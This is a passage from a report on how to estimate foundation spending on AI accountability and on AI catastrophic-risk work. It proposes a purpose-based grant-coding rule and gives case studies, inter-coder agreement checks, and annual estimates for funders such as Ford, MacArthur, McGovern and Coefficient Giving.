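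Both records name the recipient as Code for Science and Society, which was DAIR's fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for projects that are not separate charities. It also sponsored Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, for which Ford Foundation approved $1.33 million in August 2023. MacArthur Foundation supported both projects through the same sponsor, along with REAL ML, a network of researchers and advocates working on algorithmic accountability. If Ford had written only "core support", Candid might have used the sponsor's codes instead, which could cover its work on open technology but not AI.

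A grant can also have several subject codes, and Candid usually cannot tell how much of the money is for each. If it codes a $1 million grant under both AI and health, the full $1 million appears in a search for either subject.

### Sorting by funder

Funders support too many causes for every Coefficient Giving grant to count as catastrophic-risk money, or every Ford or MacArthur grant as accountability money. For example, ten grants that Open Philanthropy listed together on its website come to $15.2 million. They include $1.3 million for farm animals in Spain, $1.1 million for high-skilled immigration to the United States and $333,554 for fish welfare in Norway. Without these three, the total is $12.5 million.

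Counting only the grants that Open Philanthropy filed under risks from advanced AI gives $10.7 million. This is too low because it leaves out two grants, together worth $1.8 million, to a London center for AI safety research and a program that trains engineers for AI alignment. Open Philanthropy filed those two under a program for building up work on catastrophic risks in general. For these ten grants, counting by program gives a total that is 14% too low, while counting everything from the funder gives one that is 22% too high.

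Grants that concern AI but not catastrophe are easier to misclassify than grants for unrelated causes such as fish welfare. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals, offers $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI could change health and prosperity, especially for the global poor. Coefficient wants proposals about outcomes that are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous", and it distinguishes the call from its AI fund for catastrophic risks. An estimate that sorts grants by funder would still count all of this money as catastrophic-risk philanthropy.

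Sorting grants by funder can also put similar projects in different totals. The McGovern list includes $400,000 to help journalists report on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for the same kind of reporting but gets much of its support from catastrophic-risk funders. A reader might not be able to tell which articles came from which grant.

### A rule based on purpose

A better approach is to code each grant by what the money is for. The estimator should start with the grant's own description. If it is too vague, the next best evidence is the program under which the funder filed the grant, followed by the main work of the project or recipient. The questions go in this order:

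1. **Has a funder approved money for a named recipient?** If not, code the subject provisionally, but do not add any money to the totals.
2. **Is AI a subject of the work?** If it is the main subject, continue. If it is one topic among several, continue, but the grant can enter only the broad count. If AI is not a subject, leave the grant out.
3. **Does the work examine, govern or secure AI, or does it only use AI?** Leave out grants that only use it. If the work does both, go by the main purpose, and use only the broad count if the main purpose is unclear.
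4. **What harm does the work aim to reduce?** Very large harms, such as loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, belong to catastrophic risk. Harms to rights, fairness, labor, democracy or public oversight belong to accountability. If the work clearly covers both, or the evidence does not settle the matter, enter the grant in both broad counts and neither narrow count. If the work addresses neither, leave it out.
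5. **How much of the grant should count?** Count all of it if the money can go only to relevant work. Otherwise, use one of the methods for mixed recipients described below.

The narrow count includes only grants that pass every question and whose category is clear. Some borderline grants can appear in both broad counts, so adding those two totals would count some money twice.

The estimator asks about use before harm to avoid counting projects that use AI against other dangers. A project that uses AI to detect new viruses might help prevent a catastrophe, but AI is not the source of the danger. Question 3 excludes it before the estimator has to consider how many people a pandemic could kill.

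None of the questions depends on who the funder is, although a program label may help when a grant's description is vague. The estimator should record the funder separately, because using the funder's name to decide the category would make it impossible to measure how much Coefficient gives for accountability work, or how much mainstream foundations give for work on catastrophic risk.

### Eight cases

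The rule is easiest to apply when an organization works on one problem. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,866,559 for general support, which meant the center could spend the money as it liked. The whole grant still belongs in the narrow catastrophic-risk count because the center works to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Oxford $264,666 over two years for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft. The grant description does not specify what harm a theft could cause. A thief might copy a company's product, or might remove a model's safeguards and use it to plan an attack. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which is enough to put it in the narrow count for catastrophic risk. Another coder could reasonably classify it as ordinary cybersecurity and include it only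 in the broad count.

DAIR's $3.7 million in start-up funding belongs in the narrow accountability count, though the classification is not obvious. MacArthur wrote that the institute would build AI systems to benefit marginalized groups as well as examine existing systems for harm. *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) gives a clearer account of DAIR's main purpose, which was to counter the influence of large technology companies on how AI is developed and used. Rockefeller's grant should be counted with the rest, despite the wording of its record, because it helped start the same institute.

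The Knight Foundation's support for a technology institute at Georgetown University is a more doubtful case. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2023 that Knight would spend $30 million on the institute, and cited it as an example of foundations funding AI ethics. But Knight Foundation's *A New Effort Aims to Ensure that the Future of Information Serves* gives $30 million as the combined commitment of Knight and Georgetown, without saying how much each would pay. It also does not mention AI, though Georgetown University's *Georgetown, Knight Foundation Commit $30M to New Institute on Tech Policy* (2023) does, alongside misinformation, election security, surveillance and data-driven bias.

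AI is therefore one topic among several, and only Knight's share can be included in the broad accountability count. Kindora lists a $4 million grant from Knight to Georgetown for 2025. It seems to be for this institute, and $4 million is a safer figure to use than $30 million. Later support has been even less specific to AI. In May 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for the institute's research on the governance and design of online platforms, transparency and competition.

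The grant's title is worth checking because the recipient's name can be ambiguous. Georgetown also houses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy has funded, so a record that gives only "Georgetown University" could refer to either organization.

Coefficient's call on global health and AI adds nothing to the spending totals until Coefficient names recipients, and the estimator will then have to code each grant separately. Its examples include a quarterly tracker of how AI affects jobs and incomes in outsourcing and content moderation, and a project to help regulators in poorer countries oversee automated hiring. Both would fit the accountability definition, and the second could probably go in the narrow count. But Coefficient also suggests work on mobile phone access and on clinical trials for new treatments. Those grants might be valuable preparation for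 advanced AI without fitting either definition.

The Tarbell Center pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). An earlier plan on Manifund was for a $500,000 pilot program to fund newsrooms in 2026. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among Tarbell's funders. But reporting on AI also serves public oversight, whatever its funders' reasons for supporting it, so the fund provisionally belongs in both broad counts.

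The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it in September with more than 50 members from technology, research, philanthropy and other fields. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and its plans include coordinating policy and designing its own AI systems. Its steering committee includes Omidyar Network and Mila, a Canadian research institute that received $2 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety. A grant for the coalition's general work would belong in both broad counts, but the coalition's launch is not a grant and adds nothing to either total.

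The table also includes the $600,000 grant for newsroom fundraising tools, which the rule excludes because the grantee only uses AI.

| Grant or program | Money to count now | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR's start-up funding | $3.7 million | Accountability | Accountability |
| Center for AI Safety, general support | $1.9 million | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Oxford project on AI theft | $0.3 million | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
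| Knight's support for the Georgetown institute | $4 million found; full share unknown | Neither | Accountability |
| Coefficient's call on health and AI | None yet; $10–30 million planned | Decide grant by grant | Accountability for some grants |
| Tarbell's journalism fund | None yet; $10 million pledged | Neither | Both |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | None; not a grant | Neither | Both |
| AI fundraising tools for newsrooms | None | Neither | Neither |

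For these cases, the narrow count gives $3.7 million for accountability and about $2.1 million for catastrophic risk. Adding the $4 million Knight grant raises the broad accountability total to $7.7 million. Relying on the newspaper's figure would give $33.7 million. Sorting by funder and treating Coefficient's call as money already granted could raise the catastrophic-risk total to $32.1 million. These cases are unusually difficult, so their totals don't indicate the size of either field, but they show that one large doubtful item can outweigh several clear ones.

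### General support and mixed recipients

A general-support grant to DAIR or the Center for AI Safety is easy to count because all of the organization's work fits one definition. When such a grant goes to a civil-rights group that works on policing, voting and algorithms, the estimator can count all of it, none of it or a share.

Suppose a foundation gives a group $2 million for general support, and 15% of the group's program spending goes to work on algorithms. Counting the whole grant adds $2 million to the accountability total, counting only that share adds $300,000, and excluding the grant adds nothing. For 20 similar grants, the amounts are $40 million, $6 million and nothing.

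Counting all general support to organizations that do some work on AI greatly exaggerates the money for AI, though the total can serve as an upper limit or as a measure of those organizations' resources. A count that excludes this support is easy to check, but it leaves out work that the foundation may have intended to support. A foundation might choose general support because it wants the group to decide how much effort to put into algorithms.

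Counting a share of the grant is usually the most realistic option, but the right percentage can be hard to find. US charities describe their three largest programs on their tax returns, with the cost of each, but work on algorithms may be part of a larger program on criminal justice or employment. The estimator then has to ask the group or make a rough guess from its staff list. Even an accurate percentage, say 15%, describes the group's average spending. If a new $2 million grant allowed the group to hire its first team of AI specialists, counting only 15% of that grant would be too low.

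A reasonable compromise is to leave general support for mixed recipients out of the narrow count and include a share of it in the broad count. Anyone making the estimate should publish the percentage used for each large recipient so that others can change it. If there is no basis for a percentage, listing the grant separately is better than inventing one.

Funders sometimes reveal later how a recipient used flexible money. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large research organization, $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. This rules out most of RAND's other work, but the center's name suggests a broader focus than AI. Open Philanthropy filed the gift under AI risk, which supports including it in the broad count. Including all $6 million in the narrow count would require more detail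 about the center's projects.

Excluding general support probably lowers the accountability total more than the catastrophic-risk total. Mainstream foundations support many civil-rights, labor and consumer groups that do only a little work on AI. Catastrophic-risk funders also support mixed organizations such as RAND, but many of their grantees were founded to work on AI or on catastrophic risks generally. If the narrow count shows a large gap between the two groups of funders, some of it may come from the different kinds of organizations they support.

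### Checking whether two coders agree

Two people may apply the same written rule differently. To check, researchers can have them code the same sample independently and compare their answers. The Nonprofit Open Data Collective, which works on classifying nonprofits, had three people code the same sample as a baseline for judging software. Its researchers expect that categories people find hard to apply will also be hard for software to predict. Herzog and colleagues, who coded many of their entries by hand, do not report such a test.

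Suppose two coders each read 50 grants and decide whether to include them in the narrow accountability count:

| | Coder B includes | Coder B leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A includes** | 20 | 5 |
| **Coder A leaves out** | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 grants, or 80%. Some of that agreement could be luck. Each coder includes half the grants, so if they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two coders, adjusts for this:

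kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Many researchers look for at least 0.6 or 0.7, but those cutoffs are conventions.

The adjustment matters most when few grants in the sample are relevant. Suppose both coders include the same 2 grants, both leave out the same 40, and each includes 4 that the other leaves out. They now agree on 84% of the grants, more than before. But each leaves out 44 of the 50, so they would agree about 79% of the time by chance alone, and kappa falls to 0.24. Of the 10 grants that at least one coder included, both included only 2.

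A sample from a foundation's complete grant list would have this problem, because most of the grants have nothing to do with AI. It makes sense to remove the obviously irrelevant grants first and test the coders on the rest, with extra borderline cases. When coders disagree, they can discuss why, revise the rule's wording and try again with a new sample. Reusing the old sample would mostly test whether they remembered the discussion.

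Kappa gives a $50,000 grant the same weight as a $30 million grant, so an estimator should also report how much money is in dispute. Two coders who disagreed only about the Georgetown institute would agree on seven of the eight cases in the table, but by the newspaper's $30 million figure they would disagree about more than 80% of the approved money they had reviewed. For a spending total, a second reader is most useful on the largest grants.

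## What mainstream foundations spend on AI accountability

Mainstream foundations probably committed between $30 million and $90 million to AI accountability work in 2025. The range is wide because most of them fund this work through broader programs on technology, democracy or labor, and they rarely publish separate figures for AI. The best-known numbers come from three joint announcements, of $26 million, $200 million and $500 million. These partly overlap with the foundations' own budgets, and the last two probably overlap with each other, so adding them all up would count some money twice.

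### Ford and MacArthur

Ford's main source of AI grants appears to be its Technology and Society program, which also works on internet policy and digital infrastructure. Ford Foundation's *Technology and Society* (2021) puts the program's annual budget at $14 million. It lists $7 million for international work, which may be part of the $14 million. Ford also lists a $50 million fund for public interest technology covering 2020 to 2022, or $16.7 million a year, and $38 million under BUILD, its scheme of long-term, flexible grants. BUILD grants typically last five years, so the $38 million would come to about $7.6 million a year.

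The budget, the fund and the BUILD money come to about $38 million a year around 2021. Only part of that can have gone to AI accountability, because Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* describes other aims for the same money, such as training more developers to maintain the technical foundations of the internet. A guess that a quarter of the total went to AI accountability puts Ford's spending on it at about $10 million a year, and a guess of half puts it at about $19 million.

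Individual grants give a firmer but much lower figure. In 2023 Ford approved $1.1 million for DAIR and $1.33 million for the Algorithmic Justice League. That November it approved another $200,000 for a working group on AI policy (Ford Foundation, *Institute for Advanced Study*). These grants total about $2.6 million, and Ford very likely made other AI grants that year.

MacArthur's clearest figure comes from its more recent *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, which lists eight grants made in support of Humanity AI. The AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each. Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each. MacArthur calls the list representative, but the eight grants add up to the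 full $10 million.

About $6.5 million of this is clearly accountability work, such as AI Now's research on AI in national security and the Pulitzer Center's network of reporters investigating AI. Only a broad count would include the London School of Economics' $2 million grant for a forum on AI and social science and New America's grant for a dialogue on AI and geopolitics. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group is building AI infrastructure for civil society, which is closer to using AI than to examining it.

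MacArthur's future totals may be harder to interpret. The foundation is setting up a program called AI Opportunity, which it describes as expanding who creates, uses and benefits from AI, with a focus on the economy and the workforce. Some of the program's grants could protect workers, while others could just help people use AI, so counting the whole program would probably overstate the growth in accountability money.

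### Omidyar Network and Luminate

Omidyar Network's foundation gives away far more than it spends on AI. Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund*, which uses the foundation's tax return for fiscal 2025, reports annual giving of $37.7 million. It lists 50 grants of $250,000 or more, totaling $21.9 million. The largest went to research on political economy at the Santa Fe Institute, and many others to labor organizing, antitrust work and civic groups.

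Seven of the 50 are clearly about AI's effects on society:

- Partnership on AI, for responsible technology ($405,859)
- DAIR ($300,000)
- Data & Society, for general support ($300,000)
- Rochester Institute of Technology, for tools to identify deepfakes ($275,000)
- Carnegie Mellon University, for its Open Forum for AI ($250,000)
- the Social Science Research Council, for research on AI ($250,000)
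- the Associated Press, for reporting on the impacts of generative AI ($250,000)

These grants total $2 million, or 9% of the money on the list. Four more grants could be included in a broad count, among them one to the AFL-CIO's technology institute and one to an Atlantic Council project on democracy and technology. They would raise the total to $3.3 million, or 15%. If the same shares apply to the foundation's smaller grants, it spent between $3.5 million and $5.6 million on AI accountability that year.

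This calculation is uncertain because some entries appear two or three times with the same amount and purpose, and these could be separate installments or repeated rows. The list also omits anything Omidyar Network paid through its LLC, so the real total could be higher.

Luminate, a separate organization founded by The Omidyar Group, gave $10 million to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which ran from 2017 to 2022. That averages $1.7 million a year, but it covers only one of Luminate's commitments.

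### The remaining funders

Most of the available figures for the other funders are also contributions to joint efforts. Knight gave $5 million to the same initiative, and Hewlett gave $1 million. Knight's other known grant is the $4 million it gave Georgetown University in 2025, probably for the university's technology institute.

Open Society, Mozilla and Kapor joined the $200 million pledge of 2023, but the announcements do not break that sum down by member. Mozilla and Kapor are also members of Humanity AI. Open Society is not a founding partner, so its spending would come on top of the coalition's $500 million. Siegel Family Endowment joined Humanity AI but was not part of the 2023 group. It had earlier supported a White House commitment on public interest technology, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) also lists Ford and Pivotal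 Ventures as supporters.

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from several foundations for civil society groups in Europe. Some of those foundations are also listed here separately, so the fund's grants partly overlap with theirs.

| Funder | Available figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | About $38 million a year around 2021 | The technology program, the public interest technology fund and BUILD grants |
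| MacArthur | $10 million since October 2025 | Eight grants supporting Humanity AI |
| Omidyar Network | $37.7 million in fiscal 2025 | All giving by its foundation; about $3.5–5.6 million may be for AI accountability |
| Luminate | $10 million for 2017–2022 | Its share of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative |
| Knight | $5 million for 2017–2022; $4 million in 2025 | Its share of the initiative; a grant to Georgetown |
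| Hewlett | $1 million for 2017–2022 | Its share of the initiative |
| Open Society | Part of over $200 million | The 2023 pledge |
| Mozilla and Kapor | Parts of over $200 million and of $500 million | The 2023 pledge and Humanity AI |
| Siegel | Part of $500 million | Humanity AI |
| European AI & Society Fund | Not estimated separately | Pooled grants in Europe |

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

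The first of the three joint efforts is the best documented. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative* announced it in January 2017, with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as its two main institutions. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) puts the total at $26 million and lists $10 million from Luminate, $10 million from Reid Hoffman and the contributions from Knight and Hewlett. The launch announcement also named the investor Jim Pallotta as a funder, which may explain the $1 million difference.

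Most of the money reached recipients. Etulain and colleagues describe three kinds of award:

| Type of award | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two main institutions | 5 | $14.5 million |
| Grants to organizations the initiative's leaders knew of | 29 | $8.1 million |
| Prizes from an open call on AI and the news | 7 | $0.75 million |

That is $23.3 million, about 90% of the amount raised. The rest presumably paid for running costs, which included a director and the evaluation.

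The $26 million averages $4.3 million a year over six years, but the initiative did not pay it out evenly. Berkman Klein received annual grants from 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab received them in 2017 and 2018. Those five grants averaged $2.9 million, so the two institutions probably received about $5.8 million between them in 2018 and nothing from this source after 2019. If the 29 smaller grants were spread evenly over the six years, the initiative paid out about $7 million in 2018 but little more than $1 million in 2021.

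The fund was new, although the two universities used some of their grants for existing projects. Hoffman, an individual technology donor rather than a mainstream foundation, supplied 38% of the money, so an estimate limited to foundations would start from $16 million.

The initiative's grants were also small compared with what some recipients went on to raise. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology companies, used its grant as seed funding and had raised $25 million by the time the grant ended. That is almost as much as the whole initiative raised, and a total that counts only joint funds would exclude it.

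### The ten-foundation pledge of 2023

On November 1, 2023, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) reported that ten foundations had "collectively committed more than $200 million" to the vice president's priorities for AI. The foundations were Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Omidyar Network, Open Society, Mozilla, Kapor, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons and the Wallace Global Fund.

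The coalition's members described the $200 million differently. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition* (2023) describes the coalition as joining forces "to invest $200 million", which sounds like future spending. But MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* states that members were "already investing" more than that amount. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* states that the members "collectively have $200 million invested in this field".

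MacArthur's and Open Society's wording is more specific than Mozilla's, and the rest of the evidence supports it. The joint statement in Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* illustrates the pledge with "ongoing work" that builds on years of investment. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* also reported that members had already begun distributing grants. So most or all of the $200 million was probably money the foundations had already given or planned to give. The members promised to coordinate new grants, but they gave no separate amount for them.

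The pledge also has no time period, which makes an annual figure very uncertain. If the $200 million covered three years of grants, it came to about $67 million a year. If it covered everything the members had committed since 2017, when the first joint fund opened, it came to about $29 million a year.

Some of the money also falls outside accountability. One of the coalition's five priorities was using AI to improve people's quality of life, with examples including new educational opportunities and technology development. If the money were split equally among the five priorities, about $40 million would go to this one. Much of that could fund AI for good, though some of the projects train policymakers, which might count as accountability.

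The announcements do not list the grants behind the $200 million, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much reached recipients. The pledge still gives a rough measure of what ten active foundations were doing by late 2023. Treating it as $200 million of new money and adding Ford's and MacArthur's own grants for the same period would overstate the total.

### Humanity AI

Six of those ten foundations also founded Humanity AI in October 2025: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Omidyar Network, Mozilla and Kapor. The other four founders were Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) lists Omidyar Network and MacArthur as co-chairs.

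The coalition's members make "aligned" grants from their own budgets to recipients they choose, and they also pay into a pooled fund that makes its own grants. The launch announcement described the $500 million as driving "new investments", which could mean that each foundation will spend more on AI than before, or only that it will approve new grants. In the second sense, a renewed grant to a group the foundation has supported for years counts as a new investment, even if the foundation's AI spending stays the same.

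The difference could be large. If the ten members were already giving, for example, $40 million a year to work that fits the coalition's aims, only $60 million of the headline $100 million a year would be additional. Testing this would require comparing each member's AI grants from before and after October 2025. MacArthur's eight grants don't settle the question, because the descriptions for AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center all refer to expanding work already under way, which could mean either additional money or existing giving under a new name.

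Some aligned grants may also fall outside accountability. Lumina, for example, is known for supporting higher education, and it might help colleges adopt AI.

The pooled fund has published its first round in detail. Ford Foundation lists ten grants of $500,000 each, announced in May 2026:

- AI Now Institute
- Center for Democracy and Technology
- Center on Resilience & Digital Justice
- Council on Foreign Relations
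- DAIR
- Kinfolk Tech
- Partnership on AI
- Pulitzer Center
- Student Defense
- TechEquity

Another $3 million supports AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how they want AI used. The Digital Public Library of America is a partner, which appears to be why the announcement counts 12 grantees. The grants total $8 million, and the rest of the announced $18 million was for the open call.

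About $6.5 million of the $8 million clearly fits the accountability definition. The Council on Foreign Relations will work on AI policy generally, and Student Defense will write guidance for colleges adopting AI, so their $1 million belongs in the broad count. Kinfolk Tech's grant, for art and technology that change how people remember, may not fit either count.

Humanity AI opened the $10 million call on September 10, 2026, and accepted applications until October 21, which left little time to choose recipients before the end of the year. Its *Open Call for Proposals* offers $75,000 to $1 million for projects lasting up to three years, so the fund could make as few as ten grants or more than a hundred. The call excludes projects that only do research and projects that mainly teach people to use AI or promote particular AI tools. Most of the money should therefore go to accountability work,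 but the call also invites communities to build their own AI systems and datasets, so an estimator will have to check those grants individually.

The $8 million in pooled grants is 8% of one year at the headline rate of $100 million. Adding MacArthur's $10 million brings the identified total to $18 million. This total differs from the $18 million in the May headline because it includes MacArthur's own grants and leaves out the open call. A steady $100 million a year would have come to about $115 million between mid-October 2025 and early December 2026.

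These two announcements account for only about a sixth of the money the headline implies, leaving a gap of nearly $100 million. Humanity AI is not necessarily behind schedule. Nine other founding members can make aligned grants, and some may have made large ones. Coalitions also tend to start slowly, and this one needed to hire an executive director and set up its fund before it could choose recipients. Until the members publish a combined list of aligned grants, $100 million a year is only a target.

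### The McGovern Foundation

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which prioritizes AI and data science, could change the accountability total more than any other funder, depending on how an estimator counts its grants. It announced $73.5 million in grants for 2024. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* reports $75.8 million across 149 grants for 2025.

Those totals exceed the grants on the foundation's lists, which add up to $63.4 million for 2025 (149 grants) and $62.2 million for 2024. The foundation calls the 2025 total "charitable spend" and has technical staff who advise nonprofits, so the remaining $11 million to $12 million a year may include their work. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs*, however, reported more than $75 million in grantmaking.

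Most of the listed grants fund "AI for good" projects. In 2025 these grants included $900,000 to forecast renewable energy in India, $700,000 for a tool that scores the risks HIV patients face in Nigeria, and $600,000 to build up an AI platform for maternal health in Africa.

Sorting both lists by purpose gives the following totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total | $73.5 million | $75.8 million |
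| Sum of the listed grants | $62.2 million | $63.4 million |
| Clearly about AI governance or rights | $6.7 million | $6.8 million |
| The same, plus borderline grants | $11.5 million | $11.9 million |
| Share of the listed grants | 11–18% | 11–19% |

The 2025 grants that clearly fund AI accountability include $750,000 for Amnesty International's work on automated government, $500,000 for the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and $250,000 for TechTonic Justice, which helps low-income communities influence decisions about AI. The largest is $1 million to the Council on Foreign Relations for tools to help policymakers govern AI.

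The borderline grants in 2025 include $1.25 million to the Aspen Institute for public understanding and policy discussion of AI, and $1 million to a United Nations office for designing AI centers in countries that lack them. Moving both into the clear group would raise that group's total by a third. Neither group includes courses that teach people to use AI, many of which McGovern funded.

Grants to the same recipient can also fall into different categories. The American Civil Liberties Union's foundation received $400,000 in 2024 for litigation and advocacy "using AI and data analytics", and $500,000 in 2025 for AI policy analysis and tests for online discrimination. Based on the descriptions alone, the first grant is for using AI and the second is for accountability, although the lawyers may have been doing similar work in both years. Including the 2024 grant would raise that year's broad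 total to $11.9 million.

Counting McGovern's full 2025 announcement as accountability money would add $75.8 million to the total, while counting only the relevant grants adds $7 million to $12 million. The difference of at least $64 million is more than twice the low estimate for the whole field in 2025.

McGovern's 2026 spending will probably need the same sorting. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000* announced money for an initiative on AI and justice, with pilots in three countries. The initiative could protect people from unfair automated decisions or use AI to improve access to courts, and only the first would clearly be accountability.

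### Estimates by year

The figures above allow rough annual estimates of spending in the field. These estimates are based mostly on commitments, with multi-year sums spread over their terms where the terms are known.

The low estimate for 2018 is the sum of the $5.8 million for Harvard and MIT and a quarter of Ford's $14 million technology budget, assuming that budget was the same in 2018 as it was three years later. The high estimate includes the initiative's full $7 million, half of Ford's budget, and an allowance of $6 million for other foundations.

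Ford's spending affects the 2021 estimates even more. The low estimate includes a quarter of its $38 million and the high estimate includes half. Both also include $2.7 million that DAIR raised from funders other than Ford and about $1.3 million from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, McGovern committed $40 million that year. The low estimate includes 11% of it and the high estimate 19%, which may be too much, since McGovern described the money as helping nonprofits use AI. The high estimate also includes $15 million for all other funders.

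For 2023 onward, the ten-foundation pledge of $200 million is a better starting point for estimates than Ford's budget. Removing a fifth for AI for good and spreading the rest over seven years gives $23 million a year, while spreading the full amount over three years gives $67 million a year. Judging by its totals for 2021 and 2024, McGovern probably made $6 million to $10 million in accountability grants in 2023. The high estimates from 2023 on also include $10 million a year for foundations outside the coalitions, such as Knight and Hewlett.

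The 2025 estimates use the same method with McGovern's actual grants. They are based on the assumption that the ten foundations from 2023 kept giving at the same rate, which is uncertain because the foundations' priorities may have changed.

The main uncertainty for 2026 is how much of Humanity AI's giving is new. The low estimate assumes that the aligned grants replace existing ones, so the $8 million in pooled grants is the only increase over 2025. The high estimate assumes that the coalition gives the full $100 million this year, all of it for accountability. Both assume that McGovern's grants stay at their 2025 level.

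The table's first column counts only clear accountability grants that appear above with a named recipient. For 2025, these are $6.8 million from McGovern, $2 million from Omidyar Network and MacArthur's $800,000 for DAIR. For 2026, they are $6.5 million from the pooled fund and $6.5 million from MacArthur's eight grants, though some of those eight may belong in late 2025. The column falls between 2021 and 2023 because fewer grants from 2023 were easy to trace, so the drop is not evidence of a trend. The low and high estimates are rounded to the nearest $5 million.

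| Year | Traced to named recipients (records) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $6 million | $10 million (mostly records) | $20 million (inference) |
| 2021 | $4 million | $20 million (inference) | $45 million (inference) |
| 2023 | $3 million | $30 million (inference) | $85 million (inference) |
| 2025 | $10 million | $30 million (inference) | $90 million (inference) |
| 2026 | $13 million | $40 million (inference) | $120 million (inference) |

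## What catastrophic-risk funders spend

Coefficient Giving made up roughly 70% to 90% of catastrophic-risk grant dollars in 2025, so an estimate for the whole group depends mostly on how the estimator counts Coefficient's grants. Coefficient has published totals for different parts of its AI work, and outsiders have added up its grants themselves. The available figures for its AI work in 2025 range from $157 million to $409 million.

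### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organizations). In September 2026, it expected its commitments for the year to pass $1 billion. These figures exclude biosecurity, which received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September.

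All of these figures are commitments, so a multiyear grant counts in full in the year Coefficient approves it. Redwood Research, a technical lab known for work on keeping control of AI systems that might misbehave, is getting more than $70 million over two years, all of which counts toward 2026. Payments in a given year can differ widely from commitments. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million renewal. Including two smaller grants, Epoch received about $26 million from Coefficient in 2026, while Coefficient's commitments to it that year came to about $71 million.

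The $1 billion was still a forecast in September, and Coefficient Giving had been much less sure in March. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year, because staff might spend their time helping to start organizations that could use more money later.

Public records confirm about half of the $1 billion so far. By November 1, 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient's grants database listed $286.9 million for the year in the two funds that support AI safety. Three large grants were missing: the $160 million for Resolution, the $70 million for Redwood and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Adding them brings the total to about $527 million. Much of the rest may be grants that Coefficient has approved but not posted because it hasn't paid them yet.

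### Does the series include policy?

Coefficient does not say whether the series includes AI policy grants. The label suggests that it does not, since policy is not among the three kinds of work listed. Coefficient also has separate policy staff, and the September announcement mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington without connecting that work to the $1 billion.

The arithmetic makes this less certain. Coefficient's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the series contains no policy grants, security and field-building must have received the other $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. Security probably received little of the 2024 money, because Open Philanthropy admitted in early 2025 that its work on protecting AI models from theft "hasn't had a clear internal owner in recent years". Field-building would then have received roughly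 two and a half times as much as technical research that year. That is a lot, though it is possible, since field-building includes fellowships, courses and career advice for a growing number of people.

The grant to Epoch, which Coefficient uses to illustrate the growth of its AI giving, is another reason for doubt. Epoch's tracking of AI progress is at least as useful to policymakers as to safety researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two people who recommended the grant, also investigated Open Philanthropy's largest early grant for AI policy. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy discussed Epoch as part of its governance and policy team's work.

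The series probably leaves out most policy advocacy but includes some research that could count as policy work under a broader definition. Because catastrophic-risk philanthropy includes policy work, the $351 million is better treated as a minimum for Coefficient's 2025 giving than as a total.

### Why other counts give different numbers

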